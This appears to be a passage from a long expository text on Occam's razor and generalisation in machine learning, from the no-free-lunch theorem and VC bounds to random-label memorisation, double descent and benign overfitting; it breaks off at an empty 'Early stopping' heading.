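In the 1990s David Wolpert proved the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which seems to make all of this pointless. He showed that every learner has the same expected error on cases outside its training set, if that error is averaged with equal weight over all possible target functions. In the example of the ten boxes, six results are known and four are hidden, so the hidden results could come out in 16 ways. If all 16 are equally likely, two of any four predictions will be right on average. The weight rule then does no better than the colour rule, or than a rule that calls only heavy boxes safe.

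The theorem also applies to methods of choosing between learners. One scientist might test several learning programs on held-out data and keep the best performer, while another keeps the worst. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, concludes that nobody has an a priori reason to prefer the first scientist's predictions. Preferring them amounts to a belief about which target functions are likely.

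So no argument from logic or probability alone can show that simple rules predict better in every domain. Domingos used the theorem to argue this, because for each domain where the simpler of two rules is more accurate, there is another where it is less accurate. But the same is true of a preference for complicated rules, or any other preference.

The theorem gives all target functions equal weight, which amounts to assuming that a coin toss decides each label. Nobody thinks that safe stacking or English spelling works like that, so the theorem does not rule out learning in the actual world. It is also consistent with the guarantee of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which only limits the gap between training error and true error. If coin tosses did decide which boxes were safe, the best weight threshold would get about half of a large training set wrong, and about half of the new boxes as well.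 The guarantee would still hold because the gap would be tiny, even though the rule would predict no better than chance.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, distinguish learners by their inputs. The no-free-lunch theorem concerns learners that take only data. Minimising training error also requires the user to supply a model class, and it can be justified relative to that class even though no class is best everywhere.

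### Does the guarantee need a simple world?

Sterkenburg argues that the case for limited model classes does not assume the truth is simple, because it concerns only means and ends. A learner that wants its training error to be informative has to use a small class, whatever process produces the data. He grants that this argument yields less than people usually want from Occam's razor. Taken to the extreme, it would recommend a class containing a single function, which has a VC dimension of 0 and a perfect guarantee but leaves nothing to learn. People avoid that extreme by using their knowledge of the domain, which the theory doesn't provide.

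The theorem of Blumer and colleagues concerns learners that keep to short hypotheses. Daniel Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, proved a similar theorem for learners that keep to an equally small number of the most complex hypotheses, and concluded that if the first theorem supports Occam's razor, the second supports its opposite. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that there is often no most complex hypothesis, because anyone can write the same function in longer and longer ways. A learner can start with the shortest descriptions and raise the length limit until the target is included, but it can't start with the longest and work down. They still agree with Herrmann that this gives no reason to think short hypotheses are more likely to be true. They see description length as just a convenient order in which to search,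 and think a learner with better information about the target should use that instead.

The order of search matters a great deal when data are limited, as Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues show. They consider two families of models, one with a lower VC dimension than the other and neither contained in the other. A member of one family generates the data, with a little noise. One learner picks the family with the lower training error, and another adds the capacity penalty first. The question is how many examples each needs before it is sure, with a given probability, to pick the family that generated the data. Their formulas give these figures for VC dimensions of 10 and 100, errors on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.2 between the best errors the two families can achieve, and 95 percent confidence:

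| Source of the data | Examples with the penalty | Examples without it |
|---|---|---|
| the simple family | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| the complex family | 85,000 | 36,000 |

In a simple world the penalty cuts the number of examples sufficient for learning to a quarter, and in a complex world it more than doubles that number. With enough data both learners find the right family in either world. These numbers are only upper limits on how many examples each learner needs, so comparing them doesn't establish which learner is slower. The paper's abstract therefore goes too far in saying that a preference for simplicity "provably slows down" learning in the complex world. Sterkenburg (2026), in a sequel also titled *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, makes this criticism but accepts the general lesson that the penalty helps only if the order of the classes suits the domain.

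He defends the penalty on the grounds that it can help a lot and can do only a little harm. With 100 nested classes of VC dimension 1 to 100, if the 25th already contains the best function, the upper bound on the learner's extra error is about 44 percent lower than if it had minimised training error over the largest class. If only the 100th contains it, the bound is about 2 percent higher. He admits that such a small increase is little comfort when the bound for the largest class was already too high to be useful. But the user can at least tell when to try a different series of classes, because a high training error in an early class suggests that the class is poor, and a function from a late class comes with a weak guarantee. The new series needs fresh data, since the guarantee covers only classes chosen in advance.

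The two papers are compatible. The guarantee that training error is informative does not require the world to be simple. Accurate prediction from a modest number of examples does depend on the world, because some small class of functions, chosen before seeing the data, must contain a good one. That function can be arbitrarily complicated, but complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones, so the difficulty in a complex domain is knowing which few of them to include.

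### Kelly's shortest route

The philosopher Kevin Kelly thinks that arguments about overfitting miss the original question, which is how simplicity helps anyone find the true theory. In *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity* (2007), he observes that a simple model can give better predictions from noisy data even when everyone knows that the truth is complex. This supports the view that the classical argument doesn't assume that the world is simple, but it also means that the argument can't answer the original question.

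Kelly's own answer concerns the disadvantage of having to change one's mind. Suppose an investigator measures an unknown polynomial curve with instruments that keep improving. If the curve is tilted, some measurement will eventually show it, though perhaps only after a very long time, but if it is flat, no finite set of measurements will ever rule out a slight tilt. Kelly calls each such discovery an effect. An investigator who follows the razor asserts only the effects found so far, and retracts a theory only when a new effect appears.

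Suppose someone guesses a tilt before there is any sign of one. The data may keep fitting a flat line, and any method guaranteed to reach the truth must eventually give up the tilt, since the line might really be flat. The tilt can then show up and force a second change of mind, where the follower of the razor needed only one. Kelly says the razor keeps the investigator on "the straightest possible path to the truth". He proves that, for every number of effects still to come, following it minimises the worst-case number of false answers and retractions, and the delay before the retractions.

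This proof relies heavily on the worst case. Outside it, an investigator who guesses that the line is tilted might be right and avoid a retraction. Kelly himself calculates that if the probability of a flat line is below one half, some investigators who violate the razor can expect fewer retractions than those who follow it. In his notebook page *Occam's Razor*, Shalizi is sympathetic to the approach but finds its definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling. In *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, Fitzpatrick (2013) objects that the theorem gives no reason to trust the current theory's predictions, because the next effect might overturn it.

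Kelly also assumes that there are finitely many effects. He notes that if there could be infinitely many, no strategy would be sure to find them all. His defence of the razor therefore applies to truths of any finite complexity, but not to domains where closer study never stops revealing new detail.

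## The view that many domains have no simple rule

Vladimir Vapnik, whose work with Chervonenkis provided the classical argument for small model classes, came to think that many real domains have no simple rule. He said so in an interview that the forum post *Link: Interview with Vladimir Vapnik* quotes at length. He said philosophy had assumed that the world is simple until machine learning produced the first examples where it isn't. The interview probably dates from 2007 or soon after, since Vapnik mentions a book from that year as recent.

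### The forest figures

Vapnik's example was the "forest" problem. Accuracy was 85 to 87 percent with 15,000 training examples and 98 percent with 500,000. He concluded that a good rule exists but "cannot be described by a very few parameters".

Vapnik's theory shows why he read the figures this way. Suppose a class with a VC dimension of 10, chosen before anyone saw the data, had contained a rule that is right 98 percent of the time. With 15,000 examples, a learner that minimised training error over that class would very probably have got at least 89 percent of new cases right. The learner in Vapnik's example did worse, so it wasn't searching a class like that. But there might still be such a class that nobody had tried.

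An invented case shows how this could happen. An airline accepts a bag if its length and width add up to less than 100 centimetres, and bags of every length and width up to 100 centimetres are equally common. On a graph of length against width, the boundary is a diagonal line. A decision tree that tests one measurement at a time can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. The best staircase with k steps misclassifies a fraction 1/(4k) of bags, so two steps give 87.5 percent accuracy and twelve steps give 98 percent. As the data accumulate, the tree can use more steps, and its accuracy climbs much as it did in the forest problem (though with far fewer examples), even though the true rule only compares a sum with a fixed limit.

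The forest data may have been different. Vapnik didn't describe them further, but their size suggests Covertype, a public dataset of about 581,000 small patches of Colorado forest, used to predict the type of tree cover from measurements such as elevation and slope. If so, with 500,000 patches in the training data, most test patches probably had a close neighbour among them, and a learner could do well by copying the neighbour's label. Such a predictor is in effect a map, which takes a lot of space to write down because it records where things happen to be. This reading supports Vapnik's claim that the good rule is long, but it also suggests that the 98 percent result might not carry over to another forest.

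### Predicting without explaining

Vapnik had already proposed ways to deal with complex worlds in *Noninductive Methods of Inference* (2006), part of the afterword to a new edition of his *Estimation of Dependences Based on Empirical Data*. He thought that classical science worked for domains with few factors, and that biologists and social scientists had copied it by building models with a few variables for phenomena that depend on a great many.

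Vapnik's first remedy was to give up explanation where it interferes with prediction. In the lecture slides *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*, he contrasts the goal of classical statistics, which is to identify the function that produced the data, with the goal of his own theory, which is only to imitate that function. Two functions with very different formulas can agree on nearly every case, and anyone who only wants predictions can use either. Parts of a decision may still be explainable. Vapnik's example is a doctor who scores a tumour by general principles, then uses the patient's family history and many other factors to decide how high a score indicates cancer. The doctor can explain the score much more easily than the threshold.

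The second remedy was to answer only the question at hand. Vapnik's imperative was "do not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". Someone who needs labels for particular cases should predict them directly, without first looking for a rule that covers all possible cases. Vapnik called this *transductive inference*.

In the ten-box example, the learner knows the results for boxes A to F, and this time it also knows the weights of G to J, though not whether they are safe. Infinitely many weight thresholds fit the six training boxes, but they differ only in what they imply about box I, which weighs 4. Box I is unsafe if the threshold is between 3 and 4, and safe if it is between 4 and 6. One way to choose is to prefer the wider gap between box weights. The gap from 4 to 6 is wider, so the learner correctly calls box I safe without having to decide whether the threshold is 4.5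 or 5.

Vapnik reports a test on data from a 2001 competition to predict whether molecules would be active as drugs. There were 1,909 training molecules and 634 test molecules, each described by 139,351 yes-or-no features. The winner among 119 competitors reached 68.1 percent accuracy. A support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest gap it can find, reached 74.5 percent when it learned a general rule from the training molecules. It reached 82.3 percent with a transductive method, which also used the unlabelled test molecules. The transductive method also cut the error rate from 30 to 15 percent in a test on sorting texts into categories.

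These results show that it helps to know which cases need answers. They are weaker evidence that the domains have no simple rule, because the transductive machine still used a single separating surface, and favoring surfaces with wide gaps is an inductive bias.

Vapnik thought his earlier theory still applied in complex worlds. In the interview he called arguments from uniform convergence "a necessity". Even in a complex world, a learner that picks a function from a class has to limit the class's variety. The afterword extends this to transductive inference, where the learner has to limit the number of different ways its functions can label the training and test cases together. Vapnik dropped the demand for few parameters and short rules, but he still held that a theory of learning has to forbid many ways of generalising.

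His imperative has held up less well. He advised against using generative models, which estimate how the data as a whole are distributed, for prediction in problems with many variables. But today's language models are generative. Developers train them on the general problem of predicting the next word of any text, and people then use them to translate, classify and answer questions. There is far more training data for the general problem than for these specific ones.

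### Large models for small samples

Vapnik's penalty for capacity makes a learner use smaller classes when data are scarce. Radford Neal argued in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996) that a Bayesian has no reason to do this. Ma (2017), in *Bayesian Learning and Overfitting*, quotes the main passages. Neal accepts that large models overfit when a learner picks the single best-fitting parameter setting, but a Bayesian learner averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by how probable each is given the data. It also chooses its model and prior before seeing the data, so the sample size can't affect the choice. If the model and prior are right for a thousand observations, Neal writes, they are right for ten. He allows smaller models only to save computation.

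It may seem that a network with ten thousand hidden units (the intermediate quantities that it computes) must allow wilder functions than one with a hundred. Neal showed that this depends on the prior. The output of a simple network is a sum of contributions from its H hidden units. Suppose the prior makes these contributions independent, with mean zero and variance σ²/H. Then the variance of the output is

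H × σ²/H = σ²,

whatever H is. As H grows, the prior over functions settles down to a fixed limit, called a Gaussian process. Beyond some size, extra units hardly change which functions the learner considers plausible.

Simple models do sometimes beat complex ones. When that happens, Neal advises working out what made the simple model succeed and building a different complex model that captures it. He considers a deliberate limit on complexity "not fruitful when the problem is evidently complex". The statistician Andrew Gelman quotes this advice in a blog post, *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), as an alternative to MacKay's account of the razor. MacKay replied that they agreed. He had a good case, since his penalty depends on the prior and not on the number of parameters, and Neal's prior still restricts the learner heavily. He grants that a wrong prior can do more damage when there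 is little data.

### Breiman's two cultures

Leo Breiman reached a similar view through consulting work. In the 1970s he tried to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead, using seven years of data on more than 450 weather variables. He fitted large linear regressions with some quadratic terms, but they gave too many false alarms to be useful. In another project he tried to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which record the weights of a molecule's fragments. The standard statistical methods were hard to adapt to these data, but a decision tree classified 95 percent of compounds correctly.

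Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers assume a form for the process that turns inputs into outputs, such as a linear equation with random noise, and then estimate its parameters. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and judge a method by its accuracy on held-out data. Breiman put 98 percent of statisticians in the first culture and thought that this had kept them from working on many interesting problems. The chlorine tree still used some theory, because it chose among 1,500 yes-or-no questions that Breiman had designed after studying what chlorine does to a mass spectrum.

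Breiman argued that data often aren't enough to identify the process that produced them. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear equation. Many of these equations typically have errors within 1 percent of the lowest, yet they imply that different variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same event.

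His other argument was that accuracy usually requires complexity. He compared single decision trees with random forests, which grow many trees with some randomness in how each one chooses its questions and then let them vote. These are some of the error rates he reported on new cases:

| Task | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
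| DNA sequences | 6.2% | 3.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Printed letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |

Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and random forests an F. He advised researchers to aim for accuracy before trying to understand the model.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman's two arguments undermine each other. If many different models are about equally accurate, some of them are probably simple. She adds that Breiman's trees came from a 1984 program that chose its questions by rules of thumb. Current programs can search for the best small tree and often find one about as accurate as a far more complicated model.

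Rudin expects this mainly where outcomes are noisy, meaning that the inputs don't fully determine the answer. Noise hides fine differences between models, so a complex model's extra detail helps little. In her work predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple linear method. She makes an exception for vision and language, where she says the inputs do determine the answer and very large networks dominate.

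Breiman's figures fit this fairly well. The forest barely improved on the single tree for diabetes, where it was still wrong about a quarter of the time, but it cut the errors on printed letters by almost three-quarters. So Rudin's reply greatly narrows Breiman's claim but does not refute it for tasks like recognizing letters. But her exception fits image labelling better than language models, because the preceding words rarely determine the next one.

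### Data in place of a theory

Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google applied this outlook to language in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). The title plays on an essay by physicist Eugene Wigner about how well mathematics works in the natural sciences. The three researchers doubted that human behaviour would ever have equally neat formulas, and pointed out that an incomplete grammar of English ran to more than 1,700 pages. They advised others to stop looking for an elegant theory and use the vast amount of text that people had already written. Simple statistics from a huge collection of text, such as counts of short word sequences, often worked better than an elaborate model with less data.

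Here, "simple" describes the learning method, not the trained model. A program that counts word sequences may be a page long, but the table of counts it produces can have billions of entries. Proponents of this view therefore favor simple learning procedures, even though they reject short rules for the domain.

Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein extended this argument to brains in *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020). In their view, brains and artificial networks both use very large numbers of parameters to fit a dense sample of the world directly, without extracting its underlying rules. They compare this to evolution, which produces well-adapted organisms without any understanding of why the adaptations work. A directly fitted model should do well on cases between its training examples and badly on cases outside their range.

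The sine curve shows both the appeal and the limits of doing without a simple rule. If its values are known at every tenth of a unit from x = 0 to x = 10, straight lines joining neighbouring points stay within about 0.001 of the curve over that range, and drawing them requires no trigonometry. The same method works for any curve that bends no more sharply. But it gives no prediction for x = 12, whereas someone who knew the rule could calculate the answer.

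Dense sampling also becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. If one input needs 100 points, a grid over two inputs needs 10,000 and a grid over ten needs 10^20. A photograph has thousands of inputs, so no training set comes close to covering the possible photographs. Direct fit therefore needs more than a large amount of data to succeed on photographs. Either real photographs must vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, or the network must have a bias that happens to suit them.

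### When complex models serve science

Breiman and Vapnik were mostly concerned with prediction. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues consider science more broadly in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), citing protein structure and climate forecasting as successes for complex models. They distinguish two senses of parsimony, fitting few possible patterns of data and having few meaningful parts, such as causes or mechanisms. Quantum electrodynamics, the physics of light and charged particles, has many parts but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is parsimonious only in the first sense.

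They argue that complex models are most useful when nobody knows which simplifications are safe. A simple model may be easy to understand, but if one of its assumptions is wrong, it can miss a pattern or show one that isn't there. Some simple models of brain activity, for example, detect rhythms when the activity is only drifting slowly. Leaving out a variable can also reverse a conclusion. In one analysis of LEGO sets, the estimated relation between price and recommended minimum age was positive, negative or absent, depending on which other variables the model included, such as the number and weight of the pieces.

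Dubova and colleagues don't recommend complexity everywhere. They report little evidence that complex models beat simple ones at predicting which offenders will be convicted again or how disadvantaged families will fare, which is consistent with Rudin's view. They disagree with Vapnik's advice to give up explanation in complex domains, and suggest fitting a complex model first and then using it to find a simpler one. Psychologists did this with about 40 million moral decisions from an online experiment, the Moral Machine, using a complex model of the decisions to improve a simpler theory of moral judgement.

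### The argument and the pseudorandom objection

The strongest argument that these authors jointly support has three premises:

1. In some domains, no short rule predicts accurately.
2. A learner that can return only short rules will stay inaccurate in those domains, however much data it gets.
3. In some of the same domains, a learner with a richer model class, enough data and a suitable inductive bias can predict accurately.

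It follows that a learner meant for prediction in those domains shouldn't be limited to short rules, and that the lack of a simple theory is no reason to expect such a learner to fail. The third premise has to include inductive bias because of the no-free-lunch theorem. Vapnik's limits on capacity and Neal's priors are two ways to provide that bias.

The weak point of this view is its claim that no short rule exists. The usual evidence is that people have searched for one without success, or that accuracy keeps rising as the data grow. But a failed search proves little, because a short rule can produce data that look random. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is a short program that turns a secret key into a long string of digits that no practical test can tell from coin tosses.

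Suppose a program of this kind combines a 128-bit key with a box's measurements to decide whether the box is safe. The whole rule, including the key, might take a few thousand bits. In principle, 150 labelled boxes are enough to identify the key, because each label rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys. But a learner would have to search through 2^128 keys, which would take about 10^19 years at a trillion keys a second. Until it found the key, it would get about half of all new boxes wrong, even after a million examples. The domain would appear to have no pattern, even though a short rule describes it perfectly.

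Defenders can reply that a short rule is no use for prediction if no learner can find it. They can weaken the first premise to say that no short rule *that a practical learner could find* predicts accurately, and adjust the second to match. The conclusion still follows, since it concerns what a learner should do, but the argument no longer shows anything about how simple the world is. In the interview, Vapnik said he thought it was wrong to assume that a few simple rules govern the world, and the forest figures can't establish that he was right.

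The pseudorandom boxes also differ from the domains in dispute because more data wouldn't help with them. In the forest problem, more data cut the error from about 14 percent to 2 percent. If a large model predicts well, the domain must contain regularities that a practical learner can find. A short rule could still be hidden there, but it would have to be one that the large model can approximate even though everyone looking for it has missed it. The airline's rule is hidden in this way from a learner that can draw only staircases. That learner lacks a better language for its rules, which somebody might supply.

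The first premise has better evidence in its original form. Some domains are full of accidents that can't be predicted from any law. Dubova and colleagues mention natural selection, a simple mechanism with very diverse results. Even someone who understands it perfectly can't work out the markings of a particular beetle without a lot of information about that beetle's ancestors and surroundings. In minimum description length terms, the law is short, but the description of the data given the law is still very long.

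The vocabulary of a language also has no simple rule. The meaning of "dog" can't be derived from its sound, so a program that predicts English well has to store many such facts one by one. Storing 50,000 of them at 20 bits each would take a million bits, far more than a short rule would. But a network with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16,000 times as many bits to write out. A domain can therefore be complex and still be much simpler than the networks that people train on it.

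## Networks that fit everything and still generalise

A network far larger than its domain requires can memorise its training data, and classical statisticians expected such networks to predict badly. Windows on Theory's *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* cites a 1992 article by Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat. They argued that general-purpose neural networks were largely inadequate for hard perception problems, and that designers would have to build in the important properties by hand. Networks later succeeded at many of those problems even though they had enough parameters to memorise every training example.

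### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, measured how much such networks can memorise. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, with a random class, so the labels no longer depended on the pictures. They then trained standard image networks on these data with the same settings as for the true labels. They also ran the test on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

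In some runs they switched off the usual *regularisers*, which are devices to discourage overfitting. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as random crops. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, and dropout disables random units during training. These are some of the results for two versions of a network called Inception:

| Data | Labels | Regularisers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
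|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | true | crops, weight decay | 100% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | true | none | 100% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | random | none | 100% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet | true | all three | 92.2% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet | true | none | 99.5% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet | random | none | 95.2% | 0.1% |

The CIFAR-10 network, which has about 1.65 million parameters, fitted 50,000 random labels perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. Its accuracy on new photographs was then no better than guessing. When the same network fitted the true labels perfectly, it classified 86 percent of new photographs correctly without any regulariser. On ImageNet, regularisers raised accuracy by 18 points, but a network trained without them was still right about 600 times as often as random guessing.

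It was surprising how easily ordinary training finds weights that fit random labels, but not that such weights exist. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n distinct inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 102,000 weights.

A plain network with 1.7 million parameters and no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours also fitted the true CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, but got only 52 percent of test photographs right. So two networks of similar size can both fit the training data perfectly, yet one can generalise much better than the other.

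### Why a small effective class is not the answer

The classical account might still hold if training reached only a small part of the model class. Some setting of the weights may amount to a lookup table for 50,000 photographs, but perhaps training never reaches such a setting. The functions it reaches might then form a class of low capacity, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis's guarantee would apply to them.

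Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random labels rule out the idea that training can reach only a small class of functions. For a small class, the guarantee that training error is close to true error holds for any source of data, including one that labels photographs at random. When labels are drawn at random from ten classes, every function has a true error of 90 percent, so the training error would also have to be close to 90 percent, but it was zero.

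Counting leads to the same conclusion. There are 10^50,000 ways to sort 50,000 photographs into ten classes. If training could reproduce only a tiny fraction of them, it would almost certainly have failed on a labelling picked at random. The functions that training can produce must therefore cover a good share of the possible labellings, and picking out one of that many takes about 166,000 bits. For a rule of that length and 50,000 examples, the Occam bound allows a gap of more than 100 percent between training and test error.

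Regularisers don't generally shrink the class enough either. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91 percent of the random labels. The one exception was AlexNet, an older network, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when Zhang and colleagues applied weight decay.

This argument is about the whole set of functions that training can reach. The function training reaches from true labels might still be unusual. For example, it might have a short description, as proponents of a simplicity bias claim.

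### Fitting the noise

A model *interpolates* when it fits its training data exactly, including the noise. Suppose that 10 percent of labels are wrong at random, so even the best possible rule disagrees with 10 percent of new labels. A network that interpolates has a training error of zero and a true error of at least 10 percent, so its generalisation gap is at least 10 percentage points, however many examples it has seen. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that, in general, no bound on this gap can fall below the noise level. Classical bounds shrink towards zero as the data accumulate, so they can't apply to a learner that always interpolates noisy data.

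The network's predictions could still be nearly as good as possible, with a true error of 11 percent that would be excellent in this domain, but its training error of zero would be a poor guide to that figure. Classical theory offered accurate prediction together with an informative training error, while interpolating networks sometimes provide only the first. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted the corrupted data perfectly, but their test error rose steadily with the share of bad labels instead of jumping to the level of guessing.

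### Double descent

In the classical picture, test error follows a U-shaped curve as the model class grows, first falling and then rising. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, looked at what happens when the class keeps growing. They trained a simple network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network computed random features of each image, and training adjusted only the weights on those features.

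Test error followed the U at first, then peaked at 10,000 features, just enough for an exact fit. At the peak, the network's classifications were useless. As Belkin and colleagues added more features, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. They named this pattern *double descent*. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it back to at least 1989 and reproduces it with a linear model.

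In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the pattern in modern image and translation networks and proposed a rule for where the peak falls. They defined the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. Test error tends to peak when this number is close to the number of training examples. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so a large network can pass through the peak during a single run, its test error falling, rising and falling again. Extra data can also move a network into the peak. In one translation experiment, networks of certain sizes did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000. The rule is informal because Nakkiran and colleagues have no principled way to set how little error counts as "almost none" or how close the two numbers must be.

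The peak was strongest when Nakkiran and colleagues had deliberately mislabelled some of the training data. With clean labels, they usually saw only a plateau on CIFAR-10, but a clear peak on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They suspect the underlying cause is any pattern the networks can't capture, whether or not it is truly random. They expect mislabelling by a pseudorandom generator would produce the same peak, even though a perfect rule for the labels would exist. If they are right, a short rule that a learner can't find, like the one for the pseudorandom boxes, would affect its test error just as noise does.

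### Why the error peaks and then falls

A small calculation reproduces the effect. Suppose that y is the sum of two features, and that there are two training cases, with features (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). The correct targets are 2 and 2.1, but someone records the second as 2.2. With two weights and two cases, the only weights that fit exactly are (0, 2), instead of the correct (1, 1). Because the two cases barely differ, fitting a recording error of 0.1 requires a large change in the weights. For a new case with features (1, 3), the model predicts 6, but the right answer is 4.

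If we add a third feature that is unrelated to y and is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, many settings of the three weights fit exactly. The one with the smallest sum of squares is about (1.00, 1.05, −0.05). For the new case it predicts 4.1 or 4.2, depending on the value of the irrelevant feature. That feature absorbs nearly all of the recording error, and its weight is so small that it adds little error to later predictions. It would not have helped if it had taken the same value in both training cases, but among many irrelevant features, some will almost certainly differ between the two cases.

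The degree-nine polynomial in the earlier example was at such a peak because it had ten coefficients for ten points. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019) gives the example of a degree-1,000 polynomial. When fitted by gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, it passes through every training point and stays quite close to the true curve.

### The smallest weights that fit

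Many settings of the weights fit once there are more weights than cases, so the result depends on which one the learner picks. Zhang and colleagues show that for linear models, gradient descent picks the smallest. Take a single observation with features (3, 1) and target 6. The weights (2, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 6) all fit it exactly. Gradient descent starts from (0, 0), and each step adds some multiple of the observation's features, so the weights stay in the ratio 3 to 1. The only weights in that ratio that fit are (1.8, 0.6). Their squares add up to 3.6, the lowest sum for any exact fit. With several observations, the formula for this *minimum-norm* solution is

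w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

where each row of X holds the features of one observation and y holds the targets.

This preference depends on the units of measurement. If the second feature is a length and we convert it from centimetres to millimetres, the observation becomes (3, 10). The smallest weights that fit are now about (0.17, 0.55), or (0.17, 5.5) in the original units. For a new case with original features (1, 2), the centimetre solution predicts 3.0 and the millimetre solution predicts 11.2. Both fit the observation exactly, and each is the smallest in its own units. Calling the smallest solution the simplest therefore requires justifying a choice of units, just as calling the shortest program the simplest requires justifying a choice of language.

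Small weights are also an unreliable sign of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST training data exactly, using the weights with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), and got a test error of 1.2 percent. When they passed the images through a standard set of filters beforehand, the error fell to 0.6 percent, but the norm rose from about 220 to 390.

Deep networks aren't linear, and gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the smallest weights that fit the data. *Deep networks are not too complex* describes a related result for networks that classify. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the classification, and under gradient descent these converge to values that separate the classes by at least as wide a margin as any nearby function does.

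### When interpolation is harmless

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm solution predicts almost as well as possible despite fitting noise. Their conditions concern how much the data vary in different directions, where a direction is a weighted combination of features. In the favourable case, the data vary a lot in a few strong directions and only slightly in each of a great many weak ones. The extra error that noise causes is then, up to constant factors,

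σ²(k/n + n/R).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, n is the number of training examples and k is the number of strong directions. R is the effective number of weak directions, which equals their actual number if the data vary equally in all of them and is lower if they vary mostly in a few.

With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 equal weak ones, both terms are 0.01, so the noise adds only about 2 percent of σ² to the error, before the constant factors. With 2,000 weak directions, the second term alone would be 0.5. The weak directions work like the irrelevant third feature in the calculation above. Each absorbs a little of the noise and has little influence on a new prediction. There must be far more of them than training examples, and their combined variance must be small compared with n, or the learner will recover the signal poorly.

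Whether interpolation is harmless therefore depends on the data as well as the learner. If a fixed source of data has infinitely many directions, interpolation is harmless only if their variances decline at almost exactly one particular rate. The condition is much easier to meet when the number of directions is large but finite. Bartlett and colleagues say that their theorems don't apply directly to deep networks, but the linear case refutes the old rule that an exact fit to noisy data must predict badly. Wilson makes the same point with a polynomial of degree 150 and a penalty that is larger for higher powers of x. The polynomial can fit pure noise exactly, yet it gives sensible curves for data that have a pattern.

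### Counting effective parameters

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) disputes that double descent contradicts the classical curve. Belkin and colleagues had also reported double descent for decision trees, after adding leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further and then averaging more and more full-grown trees. Curth and colleagues varied leaves and trees separately. As they added leaves, test error either followed a U-shaped curve or levelled off, and adding trees never increased it. The peak appeared only where the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier could move or remove it.

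They explain linear regression in a similar way. Up to n features, each new feature adds a weight to fit. Beyond n, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to fitting n weights to n combinations of all the features, so further features improve the combinations without adding fitted weights.

Each method predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels, which Curth and colleagues used to put them all on one scale. They define the number of effective parameters as the number of training examples times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the test cases. With 10,000 training examples, a full-grown tree that copies one training label for each new case has 10,000 effective parameters. If 100 such trees copy 100 different labels and average them, each label has a weight of 1/100 and the squares add up to 1/100. The forest therefore has only 100 effective parameters, although it has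 100 times as many leaves as the single tree. The test error curves for trees, boosting and linear regression become U-shaped again when plotted against this count.

This recovers the classical curve but not the classical guarantee, because Vapnik and Chervonenkis used a capacity that anyone can calculate before seeing the data, whereas the effective count depends on the trained model and the test cases. The effective count does describe well how much a model averages over its training labels, and it helps explain how a forest can copy every noisy training label and still smooth out the noise on new cases.

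Curth and colleagues left deep networks for later work. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends the count of effective parameters to networks trained on CIFAR-10. Once networks were large enough to fit the training data exactly, increasing their size further reduced the number of effective parameters they used on test images, while the number on training images kept rising.

### Early stopping

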